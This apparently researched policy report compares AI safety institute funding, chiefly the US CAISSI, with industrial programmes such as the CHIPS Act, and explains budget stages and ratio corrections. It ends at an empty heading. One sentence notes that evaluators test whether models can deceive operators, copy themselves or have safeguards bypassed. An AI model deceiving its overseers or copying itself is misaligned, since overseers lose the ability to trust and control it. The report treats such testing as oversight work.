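# AI safety institute budgets compared with national AI industrial and compute programmes

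## What safety institutes and AI industrial programmes are, and how public money is counted

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and ten governments and blocs now belong to an international network of such bodies. Most of these governments and blocs also have AI industrial programmes, which pay for chip factories, supercomputers, AI companies or AI research to raise their own AI capability.

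Commentators often compare a safety institute's budget with an industrial programme's, usually to show how little goes to safety. The budget ratio is the institute's money divided by the programme's, and both amounts are hard to define. Some institutes do work that has little to do with safety, and some industrial programmes consist largely of loans or money from other funders. A press release, a statute and the accounts can also each give a different but correct figure for the same programme.

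### What a safety institute does

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the fullest early account of what a safety institute does. It sets out three tasks for the UK institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, whether users can get around its safeguards, whether it manipulates people or treats groups unfairly, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute undertook to test models both before and after companies release them. The government ruled out a regulatory role for the institute, which cannot stop a release and does not certify systems as safe.

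The American institute has moved further from that description. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The newest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" but did not alter the legal definitions (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Anyone searching American budget papers now needs to use both terms.

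CAISSI still writes guidelines and, under voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes assessing the state of international competition, looking for back doors in adversaries' systems, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Part of its budget therefore pays for trade and security work that the British founding paper did not mention. The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act as well as studying models, so some of its staff costs are those of a regulator.

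### How the institutes arose

The British institute grew out of a government team first named the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Prime Minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023. On 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent body. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the safety research and evaluations moved to the institute, while the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sums announced for the taskforce before then covered both kinds of work, so they are a poor guide to what the UK was spending on safety at the time.

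Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, promised at Bletchley that an American institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* counted Singapore as the third country in this first wave. Other countries followed after a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science.

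Building on that statement, officials met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They agreed to work together on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and involving countries with less technical capacity.

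The membership has not changed since, but in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's work looks much the same. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the members' first joint guidance, which they had just finished when they met again in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities.

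### What an institute spends money on

An AI safety institute consists mostly of its staff, who could work for AI companies instead. At the time of its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute in London had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Its successor, the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff, some of them former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

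The next expense is computing. Evaluators run a model many times, on many tasks and with different prompts and tools, because a single attempt is weak evidence of what the model can do. Research on safeguards may also involve training or modifying models, which takes more computing power. Institutes also pay contractors to build tests or supply specialist knowledge, and give academics grants for research that the institutes do not do themselves.

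Some of what an institute needs never appears as spending. The AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models, and CAISSI relies on agreements with developers. Such access is in-kind support, a resource provided instead of cash, as are donated computing credits and staff on loan from other agencies. France's institute has written advice for evaluators who are short of time, compute, access and expertise. A bigger budget can more or less buy time, compute and expertise, but access depends mainly on whether companies agree to give it.

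A safety institute pays mainly for staff, and also for computing, while a chip programme pays for buildings and machinery that cost billions before they produce anything. Even a generously funded institute would therefore have a tiny budget by comparison. A small ratio of institute to programme spending is weak evidence of neglect until someone has worked out what the institute's tasks would cost.

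### The main kinds of industrial programme

Chip subsidies are the largest AI industrial programmes in several countries. In the United States, the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build or expand chip factories. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) covers the forms of federal help for these factories: grants, loans, loan guarantees and a tax credit. Only the grants resemble an institute's budget. A tax credit is mostly tax that the government does not collect, and Congress does not vote a yearly sum for it.

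US federal accounts record a loan at its estimated lifetime cost in present value, with future repayments discounted to today's money, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). If the government lends $1 billion and expects repayments worth $900 million today, the budget shows a cost of $100 million, while a press release will normally give the full $1 billion.

Public supercomputers give researchers and smaller companies computing power that they could not afford alone. The British government announced one of these, Isambard-AI, two months before it published the institute's founding paper. Here the headline sum may include money that the government never spent. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced a computing consortium of 15 universities in the south-east and neighbouring states, and Gregory (2026), in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing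 consortium*, quoted the University of Kentucky's president on "$1 billion already collectively invested". That is a sum the universities had put in before the announcement, and not a new federal grant. (The "UK" of the title is the university.)

Governments can support data centres with almost no spending. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists faster federal permits for data centres among the administration's main actions. A quicker permit may be worth a great deal to a developer but takes only some officials' time. Other countries offer land, grid connections or cheap electricity, which are equally hard to find in a budget.

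Equity funds buy shares in companies, so the state gets an asset that it may later sell at a gain or a loss. These investments have become less distinct from subsidies, as the US Commerce Department now considers whether a company will give equity in return when setting the size of a chip award. Many public funds also aim to attract private investors, and governments often include the private money they hope to attract, known as mobilised investment, in the total they announce.

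Finally, research programmes tend to have no single budget. The Genesis Mission, the American programme for using AI in science, brings together 15 federal agencies, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, universities and companies. Its cost is spread across the budgets of all those agencies, some of which would have paid for similar research anyway.

### The stages of public money

Public money passes through up to seven stages, and each produces its own figure.

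An announcement comes from a president, minister or commissioner. It is not binding, and its total may cover several years. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and may specify how much the legislature could later provide for it. A request is the government's formal proposal for a given year. The legislature makes money legally available through an appropriation. A commitment, which Americans call an obligation, is a binding promise to pay, such as a signed contract or grant agreement. A payment occurs when cash leaves the government's account. The outturn is the amount recorded in the accounts for the year after it ends.

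| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | White House and agency statements | Ministers' statements; Spending Review | Commission statements and strategies |
| Authorisation | Authorisation act | Enabling law, often without a sum | Seven-year financial framework; law setting up the programme |
| Request | President's budget | Main and Supplementary Estimates | Commission's draft budget |
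| Appropriation | Appropriation act or continuing resolution | Supply and Appropriation Acts | Adopted annual budget |
| Commitment | Obligations in agency accounts | Notes to the department's annual accounts | Commitments under the annual budget |
| Payment | Outlays | Cash from the Consolidated Fund | Payments under the annual budget |
| Outturn | "Actual" column in a later President's budget | Departmental accounts; Treasury spending statistics | Annual report on budgetary and financial management |

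The gap between authorisation and appropriation is widest in the United States. An authorisation there often contains the words "there is authorized to be appropriated", followed by a sum, but provides no money until Congress passes a separate appropriation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act* compared the two for three research agencies, including NIST, covered by the research half of the 2022 chips law. For fiscal year 2023, Congress had authorised $22.4 billion and appropriated $19.6 billion. For 2024, it had authorised $26.8 billion, and the White House requested only $21.7 billion. NIST received slightly more than its authorisation in 2023, but only when counting earmarks (money that members of Congress direct to particular projects) and supplementary funds. If Congress has not passed an appropriation by 1 October, when the fiscal year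 starts, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually holds agencies at the previous year's funding level.

In Britain, by contrast, the Spending Review gives each department firm plans for several years, but these do not have the legal force of a vote in Parliament. HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), a manual for officials, explains that Parliament votes money for one financial year, from April to March, and that authority to spend whatever remains lapses at the end. Parliament votes these limits by department, and each department can move money between activities within a limit, subject to Treasury rules. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of its department, so Parliament does not vote on its budget separately, and a minister's statement or the department's accounts may be the best source for it. British accounts also record most costs when a department incurs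 them, whereas most American spending figures record cash when it is paid out, so a British outturn is similar to an American outlay but not the same measure.

Each year the EU's institutions take two budget decisions where others take one. They vote on commitments, which are the promises they may make, and separately on payments, which are the cash they may hand over for old and new promises. The Council of the EU's *2026 EU budget* sets commitments at €192.8 billion and payments at €190.1 billion. The totals are close because the EU is always paying off earlier years' promises while making new ones. A new programme, by contrast, starts with large commitments and small payments. As the European Commission's *The standard annual budget procedure* explains, the resulting backlog of unpaid commitments is normal for projects that run over many years, but counting commitments as expenditure overstates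 what a young programme has spent.

Commitments do not always turn into payments either. Federal auditors found in August 2026 that the US Commerce Department had cancelled awards representing $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had appropriated for chip research, according to a summary by Legis1.

### One programme, several figures

The American subsidy for chip factories has passed through nearly every stage, tracked by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Congress authorised the subsidy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 and appropriated $39 billion for it in 2022. The Commerce Department then had to set up an office, write a strategy and review applications before it issued the first award in September 2024. In its August 2026 update, GAO put direct funding at $31.5 billion for 49 projects by 24 companies. The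 department had paid out $13.1 billion of that, about 42 percent.

Suppose a safety institute had spent $10 million over the same years. The ratio of its spending to the appropriation would be 1 to 3,900, compared with 1 to 3,150 for the awards and 1 to 1,310 for the cash paid out. A critic of the government would probably quote the first ratio and a minister the last, and both would be correct. Only the last ratio compares money spent on both sides. The $39 billion should be compared with the amount Congress appropriated for the institute, which may be more than the $10 million it spent.

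## How to put a multi-year announcement and a yearly budget on the same footing

The ratio of an institute's funding to an industrial programme's is informative only if both amounts cover the same period and measure the same kind of cost. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* that $65 million for the Commerce Department "pales in comparison" to the billions going into AI development. The $65 million was a one-year request, and the department would have used it to promote AI as well as to make it safer. Most of the billions were companies' own money.

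A fair ratio may require matching the years and purposes of the two figures, converting currencies at a stated rate, and removing private and foreign money. It may also require separating grants from loans, guarantees, shares and tax credits, separating new money from money already announced, and checking whether the institute's budget is part of the programme.

Suppose a country announces an AI programme of 20 billion over five years and gives its safety institute 50 million a year. Private investors will provide three-quarters of the 20 billion. The public money is half grants and half loans, and the government expects to lose a tenth of the loans' face value.

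| Correction | Programme's money | Institute's money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 billion | 50 million | 1 to 400 |
| Match the years | 4 billion a year | 50 million a year | 1 to 80 |
| Remove private money | 1 billion a year | 50 million a year | 1 to 20 |
| Count loans at their cost | 550 million a year | 50 million a year | 1 to 11 |

The government's plans are the same in every row. The programme's yearly public cost is the public share of its total, with grants counted in full and loans at their loss rate, divided by the number of years: 20 billion × 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 5 = 550 million.

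### Matching the years

Dividing a total by the number of years it covers assumes that the government spends the same amount each year, but large programmes usually start slowly. If the invented programme paid out 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 billion in successive years, the second row's ratio would be 1 to 20 in the first year and 1 to 140 in the last.

The EU's Innovation Fund, which supports climate technology rather than AI, is an extreme case of spending lagging behind an announced budget. The European Court of Auditors' *Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund's budget at €40.0 billion for 2020 to 2030, or roughly €4 billion a year. By June 2025 the fund had allocated €11.6 billion to 208 projects but had paid them €331.8 million, less than 1 percent of the budget. An institute that mainly pays salaries spends most of its money in the year it receives it, so its actual spending is not comparable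 with a young programme's annualised total.

Some multi-year totals add up increases over a baseline year instead of spending. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR statement on school funding announcements* explains that a British government announcement of "£14 billion" for schools combined rises of £2.6 billion, £4.8 billion and £7.1 billion over three years, each measured from the 2019/20 level. The regulator accepted that the government had explained the figure but warned that people who read no further might take it for an annual increase. Such a total should be compared with the increases in an institute's budget over the same years, added up in the same way, not with the budget itself.

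Governments sometimes do not specify how long the money must last. When the Center for AI Policy compared institutes' funding in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, it found no duration for the EU's initial budget and assumed five years. If it had assumed three years, the yearly figure would have been two-thirds higher.

### Private and foreign money

A ratio of public budgets should exclude mobilised investment, because the government neither raises the money nor decides alone how to spend it. Such investment can still make up most of a headline figure, as it does in the EU's InvestAI initiative and in France's €109 billion of announced investment. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the EU's AI target of €20 billion a year covered both public and private investment. The Commission itself aimed to spend €1 billion a year from the EU budget.

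Governments usually estimate mobilised investment with a multiplier, the number of euros of total investment they expect for each public euro. The European Fund for Strategic Investments, launched in 2015 to revive investment after the financial crisis, is an unusually well-documented example. It was backed by a €26 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €7.5 billion from the European Investment Bank, €33.5 billion in total. With a multiplier of 15, this was meant to produce €500 billion of investment. The fund's managers reported €503 billion at the end of 2022, but the European Court of Auditors estimated in *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) that this was €131 billion too high. The managers had included €77.4 billion linked to financing that had not yet reached any final recipient, and €46.1 billion that belonged to other EU schemes.

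Even a correctly added total can overstate how much investment public support caused. The European Court of Auditors gave the example of a €15,000 project that would have gone ahead at €10,000 without the fund. Only €5,000 was additional, but the fund's method counted all €15,000. Totals for AI data centres may have the same problem, because companies were already building them before governments began to announce support.

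The multiplier greatly affects a budget ratio. With a multiplier of 15, the invented programme's public part would be about 1.3 billion over five years instead of 5 billion, and the ratio would be roughly 1 to 5 before any allowance for loans.

Foreign money needs a separate check because some of it is public. A sovereign wealth fund spends a government's money, but its investment in another country's data centres doesn't show what the host government is willing to pay. For EU programmes, the analyst also has to decide whether to count member states' contributions. If they are counted, the safety total should include what those states spend on their own institutes.

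### Loans, guarantees, shares and tax credits

Until 1992, the US budget recorded a loan as that year's net cash flow into or out of the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Treatment of Federal Credit (Direct Loans and Loan Guarantees)*. A new loan therefore looked as expensive as a grant, and a new guarantee looked almost free. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 replaced this measure with lifetime cost, which is still used today. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* explains that one purpose was to let people compare loans and guarantees directly with other kinds of help. A budget ratio also needs figures that can be compared directly.

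Officials can measure that cost in two ways, which give very different results. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $226 billion of loans and guarantees to businesses. They cost 0.1 percent of the amount lent, or $0.2 billion, under the 1990 act's method, which discounts repayments at the interest rates on Treasury securities. They cost 8.4 percent, or $19.0 billion, under the fair-value method, which adds the price a private lender would charge for market risk. The office considers fair value the more comprehensive measure. Its earlier fair-value estimate for 2026 was 12.1 percent, so the 10 percent assumed in the invented example is reasonable for fair value but much higher than the 1990 act's method would give.

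The choice of method matters little in the example. The ratio is 1 to 10 at a loss rate of 0.1 percent and about 1 to 11 at 12.1 percent. Most of the change in the ratio comes from no longer counting loans at face value.

British budgets treat the same loan differently. Under HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), a department that lends £100 and expects to lose 10 percent records the full £100 in its capital budget, which covers investment, and £10 in its resource budget, which covers day-to-day costs. The Treasury does not raise the department's resource limit to cover the £10, so the department must save that sum elsewhere. The capital figure is therefore ten times the loan's expected cost, and adding the two figures counts the expected loss twice. Loans and shares sit in a ringfenced part of the capital budget, so an analyst should be able to separate them from other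 capital spending if the department publishes that detail.

The EU's distinction between commitments and payments is about timing and doesn't show whether money is a grant or a loan. The European Commission spreads commitments fairly evenly over the EU's seven-year budget, according to its *How is the EU budget prepared?*, so an annualised EU total is a better guide to a year's commitments than to its payments. Guarantees need a separate correction. The European Court of Auditors found that claims on the €26 billion guarantee behind the European Fund for Strategic Investments had reached only €309.4 million by the end of 2023, although some of the investments run until 2080 and losses could still grow.

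Share purchases are harder to cost because their value depends on how the company performs. The American credit rules cover loans and guarantees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* notes that other yearly appropriations usually count on a cash basis. Shares bought with them therefore normally appear at their full price. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Financial Transaction Control Framework* requires the government's loans and shares, taken as a portfolio, either to earn more than the government's cost of borrowing or to have their expected cost recognised openly. The Treasury regards loans and shares that deliver a subsidy as "more akin to conventional spending". Where a government publishes no expected cost for its shares, it is safest to give two ratios, one including the full purchase price and one excluding it.

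A tax credit should be counted as the estimated revenue the government gives up. That estimate may change a good deal, since the cost depends on how much companies invest and claim.

Accounting rules may also encourage governments to lend. Britain's main debt target uses a measure that subtracts the loans the state has made and the shares it owns from what it owes, as HM Treasury's *Balance Sheet Framework* (2026) sets out. A loan that the government expects to recover therefore has little effect on the target. The 2025 Spending Review added £9.6 billion over four years to the money available for such lending, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Balance sheet impacts of the 2025 Spending Review*. A safety institute can hardly use this money, because it has no sales revenue to repay a loan.

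Counting loans at cost understates how much capital a government directs towards AI, because a loan of 1 billion pays for 1 billion of servers, whatever the government eventually loses on it. A comparison of capital should therefore use face value, which gives a ratio of 1 to 20 in the example. The ratio of 1 to 11 compares what taxpayers give up. Either is legitimate, provided the writer states which one it is.

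### New money, purpose and overlap

Governments often announce the same money twice, for example when they gather existing schemes into a new strategy. Removing old money from only one side of the comparison can be as misleading as leaving it in. Suppose 150 million of the invented programme's yearly cost had appeared in an earlier announcement. Dividing the institute's 50 million by the remaining 400 million gives a ratio of 1 to 8. But if the institute already had 40 million a year, only 10 million of its budget is new, and the ratio of new money to new money is 1 to 40.

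Correcting for purpose is the least exact of the corrections. The CHIPS Act supports factories whose chips go into cars and weapons as well as AI data centres, and there is no agreed way to separate out the AI share. American research spending is not much easier to sort. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had to assemble figures for five years of federal AI research funding from agencies' budget requests and other sources, because the government had no standardised and timely record of what Congress had authorised and appropriated (SCSP, 2024). A safety institute's budget needs the same scrutiny if its staff also enforce regulations or study foreign competitors.

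The industrial total may also include the institute's budget. In Britain, for example, the settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan includes the AI Security Institute's money. If the same were true of the invented institute, the rest of the programme would cost 500 million a year and the ratio would be 1 to 10. The overlap barely affects the headline figure, since the institute's 250 million over five years is a small part of 20 billion, but it matters more as the other corrections reduce the programme's total.

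Currency conversion is unnecessary when a country's institute and programme both have budgets in its own currency. It is needed when foreign investors pledge dollars or when someone compares institutes across countries. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* gives the UK institute's initial funding as both £100 million and $126 million, so readers can work out the rate of $1.26 to the pound and redo the conversion at a different rate, which they couldn't do from the dollar figure alone.

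### Whether headline totals reveal political priority

Some people who use uncorrected ratios would reply that the ratios are meant to show a government's priorities, not its accounting costs. They would say that a government chooses what to announce, so a leader who promises 20 billion for AI companies and never mentions the safety institute has shown what matters to that government. The Center for AI Policy made a similar argument in 2024, saying that if the executive branch and Congress really cared about international leadership, they would fund it "accordingly". Announcements also have effects of their own, since statements about public funding can influence how people view the government of the day, as the Office for Statistics Regulation points out.

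A headline total is good evidence of what a government wants credit for, and investors and officials may act on it long before the money is spent. But it is poor evidence of how much more the government values industry than safety, because its size depends on how the spending is presented. If the invented government described the same yearly spending as a ten-year plan worth 40 billion, the headline ratio would double to 1 to 800 with no change in its priorities. Because headline totals can include private money, a country with richer private investors would also appear to care less about safety.

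The ratio of 1 to 400 is wrong even as a comparison of announcements. If the government had also announced its institute's funding as a five-year package, the total would have been 250 million and the ratio 1 to 80. The argument also doesn't show that the institute has too little money for its work.

In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the Australian MP Kate Chaney called $100 million a year for her country's institute "a rounding error" against a federal budget of $735 billion. Her ratio of 1 to 7,350 needs few corrections because both figures are public money for a single year. It shows that Australia could afford the funding, but the same is true of almost any $100 million proposal, so the case for this one has to rest on what the institute would do with the money.

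Choices within a single budget are stronger evidence of priorities than a ratio between budgets. If a department has to save 50 million and takes all of it from the institute, that shows it values the institute less than the other activities it funds.

### One-off purchases and yearly salaries

Even after every correction, the two budgets differ in how long their purchases last. A salary pays for a year's work, while a supercomputer bought in one year may run for six. Suppose a government buys such a machine for 600 million, paying half in each of two years, and funds an institute at 50 million a year. The ratio of institute to machine spending is 1 to 6 in those two years, and in the next four there is no machine spending to compare. If the cost is spread over the machine's six-year life, it comes to 100 million a year and the ratio is 1 to 2. British resource budgets do something similar,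 because they include depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment the government already owns.

Spending plans for 2026 to 2030 from Britain's science and technology department show the contrast (DSIT, 2025). The budget of the Met Office, the national weather service, rises from £327 million in the first year to £456 million in the second because a contractual payment for a supercomputer falls due, then drops to £337 million in the third. The AI Security Institute's budget stays flat. A ratio between the two would change by more than a third in a year without any change in policy.

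Purchase prices can also exclude running costs. A supercomputer needs electricity, maintenance and operators every year, and this spending is the part of an industrial programme most like an institute's budget. If the announced figure excludes it, the annualised purchase price understates the programme's annual cost.

No single period suits both kinds of spending. In its *Regulatory guidance*, the Office for Statistics Regulation accepts that a multi-year total can make more sense for a capital project, such as a new railway, than for a continuing service. It also asks governments to distinguish money "per year" from money "every year", since only the second implies that the funding will continue. This distinction may matter as much to an institute as the amount. An institute with 50 million for one year can buy computing time and short contracts, but it needs the same sum every year to offer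 permanent jobs to researchers whom AI companies also want to hire.

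## United States: CAISSI beside the CHIPS Act and the Genesis Mission

CAISSI, the American safety institute, gets its money one year at a time, and Congress has never allowed it more than $10 million a year. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors. The ratio between those amounts is 1 to 5,270, probably the most extreme anyone could quote for the United States. The ratio is 1 to 660 if both sides include only what Congress provided for fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the president has requested $27 million for CAISSI. The Commerce Department's chip programmes are due no new money that year, although the department plans to commit about $7 billion left over from earlier years.

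### Ten million dollars a year

Congress first funded the institute in fiscal year 2024, with up to $10 million, and has kept that ceiling since. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement attached to the 2026 spending act, which calls for "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research at NIST, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISSI. NIST could therefore have given the centre less than $10 million without breaking the instruction.

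The money was also late. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, but the Senate did not pass the act until 15 January 2026, after a record government shutdown. The centre went more than a quarter of the year without knowing its budget.

CAISSI also has a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends to federal agencies to update their technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the appropriation and puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million. IFP acknowledges that the loan predates the centre's present mission and was meant for narrower work, mainly tests and good practice for AI that the government uses.

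NIST's accounts may show part of this loan. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a transfer of $4.3 million in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, for "IT modernization", and no such transfer for 2026. If that was the loan, less than half of it had arrived by the end of 2025. Loans also have to be repaid in later years. In June 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment to a bill on the centre that would have authorised money to reimburse loans, but she withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee. The $15 million is therefore the better estimate of what CAISSI could spend in 2026, but the ratios below use the $10 million because it better measures what Congress gave the centre.

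NIST does not commit all its AI money in the year it receives it. In 2025 it had $51.0 million for AI as a whole and committed $38.2 million. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, by using the leftover money.

### The request for 2027

NIST officials have given two figures for the request. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from June by Gates and Szakal (2026), shows the centre's funding growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The budget submission requests an increase of $16 million on a base of $11 million, "for a total effort of $27 million", and IFP uses that total.

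The difference comes from an adjustment for pay and prices. NIST requested $73.0 million for all its AI work, $17.0 million more than in 2026. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), splits that rise into $16.053 million to expand the centre and $0.947 million of adjustments to the existing budget. Those adjustments cover the whole $56 million AI portfolio, of which CAISSI is about a fifth. The slides seem to include the entire $17.0 million in the centre's increase. The right figure is $27 million, or perhaps $27.2 million with the centre's share of the adjustments.

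NIST's base of $11 million is $1 million above the ceiling Congress set for 2026, and the submission's account of the increase does not explain the difference. The request would raise the centre's budget to 2.7 times the $10 million ceiling.

The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including AI research scientists, specialists in offensive cyber operations and an "AI Standards Architect". NIST assumes recruitment will take time, so it budgets for only 25 full-time staff in the first year. Most of the technical posts carry salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, communications and other services. NIST assigns $11 million of the increase to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that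 "protects free speech and American values".

According to the submission, NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on leading models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029 if it receives the increase. Without the increase, the targets are four in 2027 and five a year from 2029.

The request would cut NIST's budget from $1,847 million to $854 million, partly by removing $663 million of earmarks. It would also cut $29.5 million from quantum research, $20.4 million from biotechnology and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy, all measured against budgets already adjusted for inflation. The expansion of CAISSI is the only programme increase in NIST's submission.

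### What Congress has done

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would give NIST more for 2027 than the president requested, but slightly less for the laboratory programmes that include CAISSI. NIST's research account would receive $1.0 billion, with $274.6 million of it reserved for earmarks. The remaining $725.4 million for the laboratories is $118.5 million less than in 2026. Giving CAISSI its $27 million would therefore require cuts to other laboratory work about as large as those the president proposed.

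The bill's paragraphs on NIST set no amount for CAISSI, but the House could still fund it, since the 2026 ceiling was also in an accompanying statement. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the fields of research that the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies. Both bills are proposals, and CAISSI's ceiling will depend on the final agreement.

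Congress missed the 1 October deadline for fiscal 2027 funding and passed a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026. Negotiators had still not settled funding levels on 19 November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under the stopgap, CAISSI began the fiscal year on about $10 million instead of $27 million. If Congress extends the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in 2025, the increase will probably be lost unless lawmakers add an exception for it.

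A separate bill would give the centre a permanent basis in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, sending it to the full House. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

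The $20 million is less than the president requested for the first year alone. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. If the bill had authorised $100 million, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

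Few who have spoken publicly about the centre's budget want to cut it. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent House appropriators a letter asking them to fund NIST and the centre above 2026 levels (ARI, 2026). The co-signers included AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software industry association. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. Congress has so far provided no increase, perhaps more because the budget process is slow and crowded than because of any organised opposition.

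### Leadership and publication

The money may now buy less than it did. An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

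Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

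Testing may be continuing despite the halt to publication, because the centre can brief agencies and developers in private. But NIST justified the 2027 increase by promising eight published reports. If the halt continues, the centre could spend a $27 million appropriation without publishing any of them, and outsiders would have little else to judge the spending by.

### The parts of the CHIPS Act

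The Commerce Department received $50 billion of the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion, with $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. The other $2.7 billion went to military chips ($2 billion), international work led by the State Department ($500 million) and training for chip workers ($200 million).

Commerce received its share in yearly instalments, with nearly half in the first year. NIST lists $6.1 billion for 2025 and $6.6 billion for 2026, the last instalment. The department committed $30.0 billion of the manufacturing money in fiscal year 2025, when it signed most of the big awards, and planned to commit $4.1 billion in 2026 and $3.3 billion in 2027. Companies receive the money as they build, so only about 42 percent of the awards had been paid out by August 2026.

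For research, by contrast, the department committed only $0.7 billion in 2025 but planned $6.4 billion for 2026 and $3.7 billion for 2027. Most of that is for a national semiconductor technology centre and for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. The late increase is probably because the department cancelled earlier research awards and could commit that money again.

Loans are a minor part so far. The act lets the department use up to $6 billion of the manufacturing money to cover the cost of loans and guarantees. NIST planned to commit $93 million to loans in 2026 and $9 million in 2027. If those sums are the loans' lifetime cost, as federal credit rules require, and the government expects to lose a tenth of what it lends, they would support about $1 billion of lending.

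The $52.7 billion excludes the tax credit, which originally refunded 25 percent of what a company invested in a chip factory. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2022 that the credit would cost about $24 billion over ten years. Adding that estimate to the $52.7 billion gives about $77 billion and a ratio of 1 to 7,700. The final cost may be much higher, since the rate has gone up and any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the credit.

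In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grant money that the department had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the rest came from a military chip programme. The public therefore got shares in return for money that Intel was already expecting as a grant. Excluding the $5.7 billion reduces the incentives that could still count as subsidy from $39 billion to $33.3 billion, or by about 15 percent.

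### How much of the chip money is for AI

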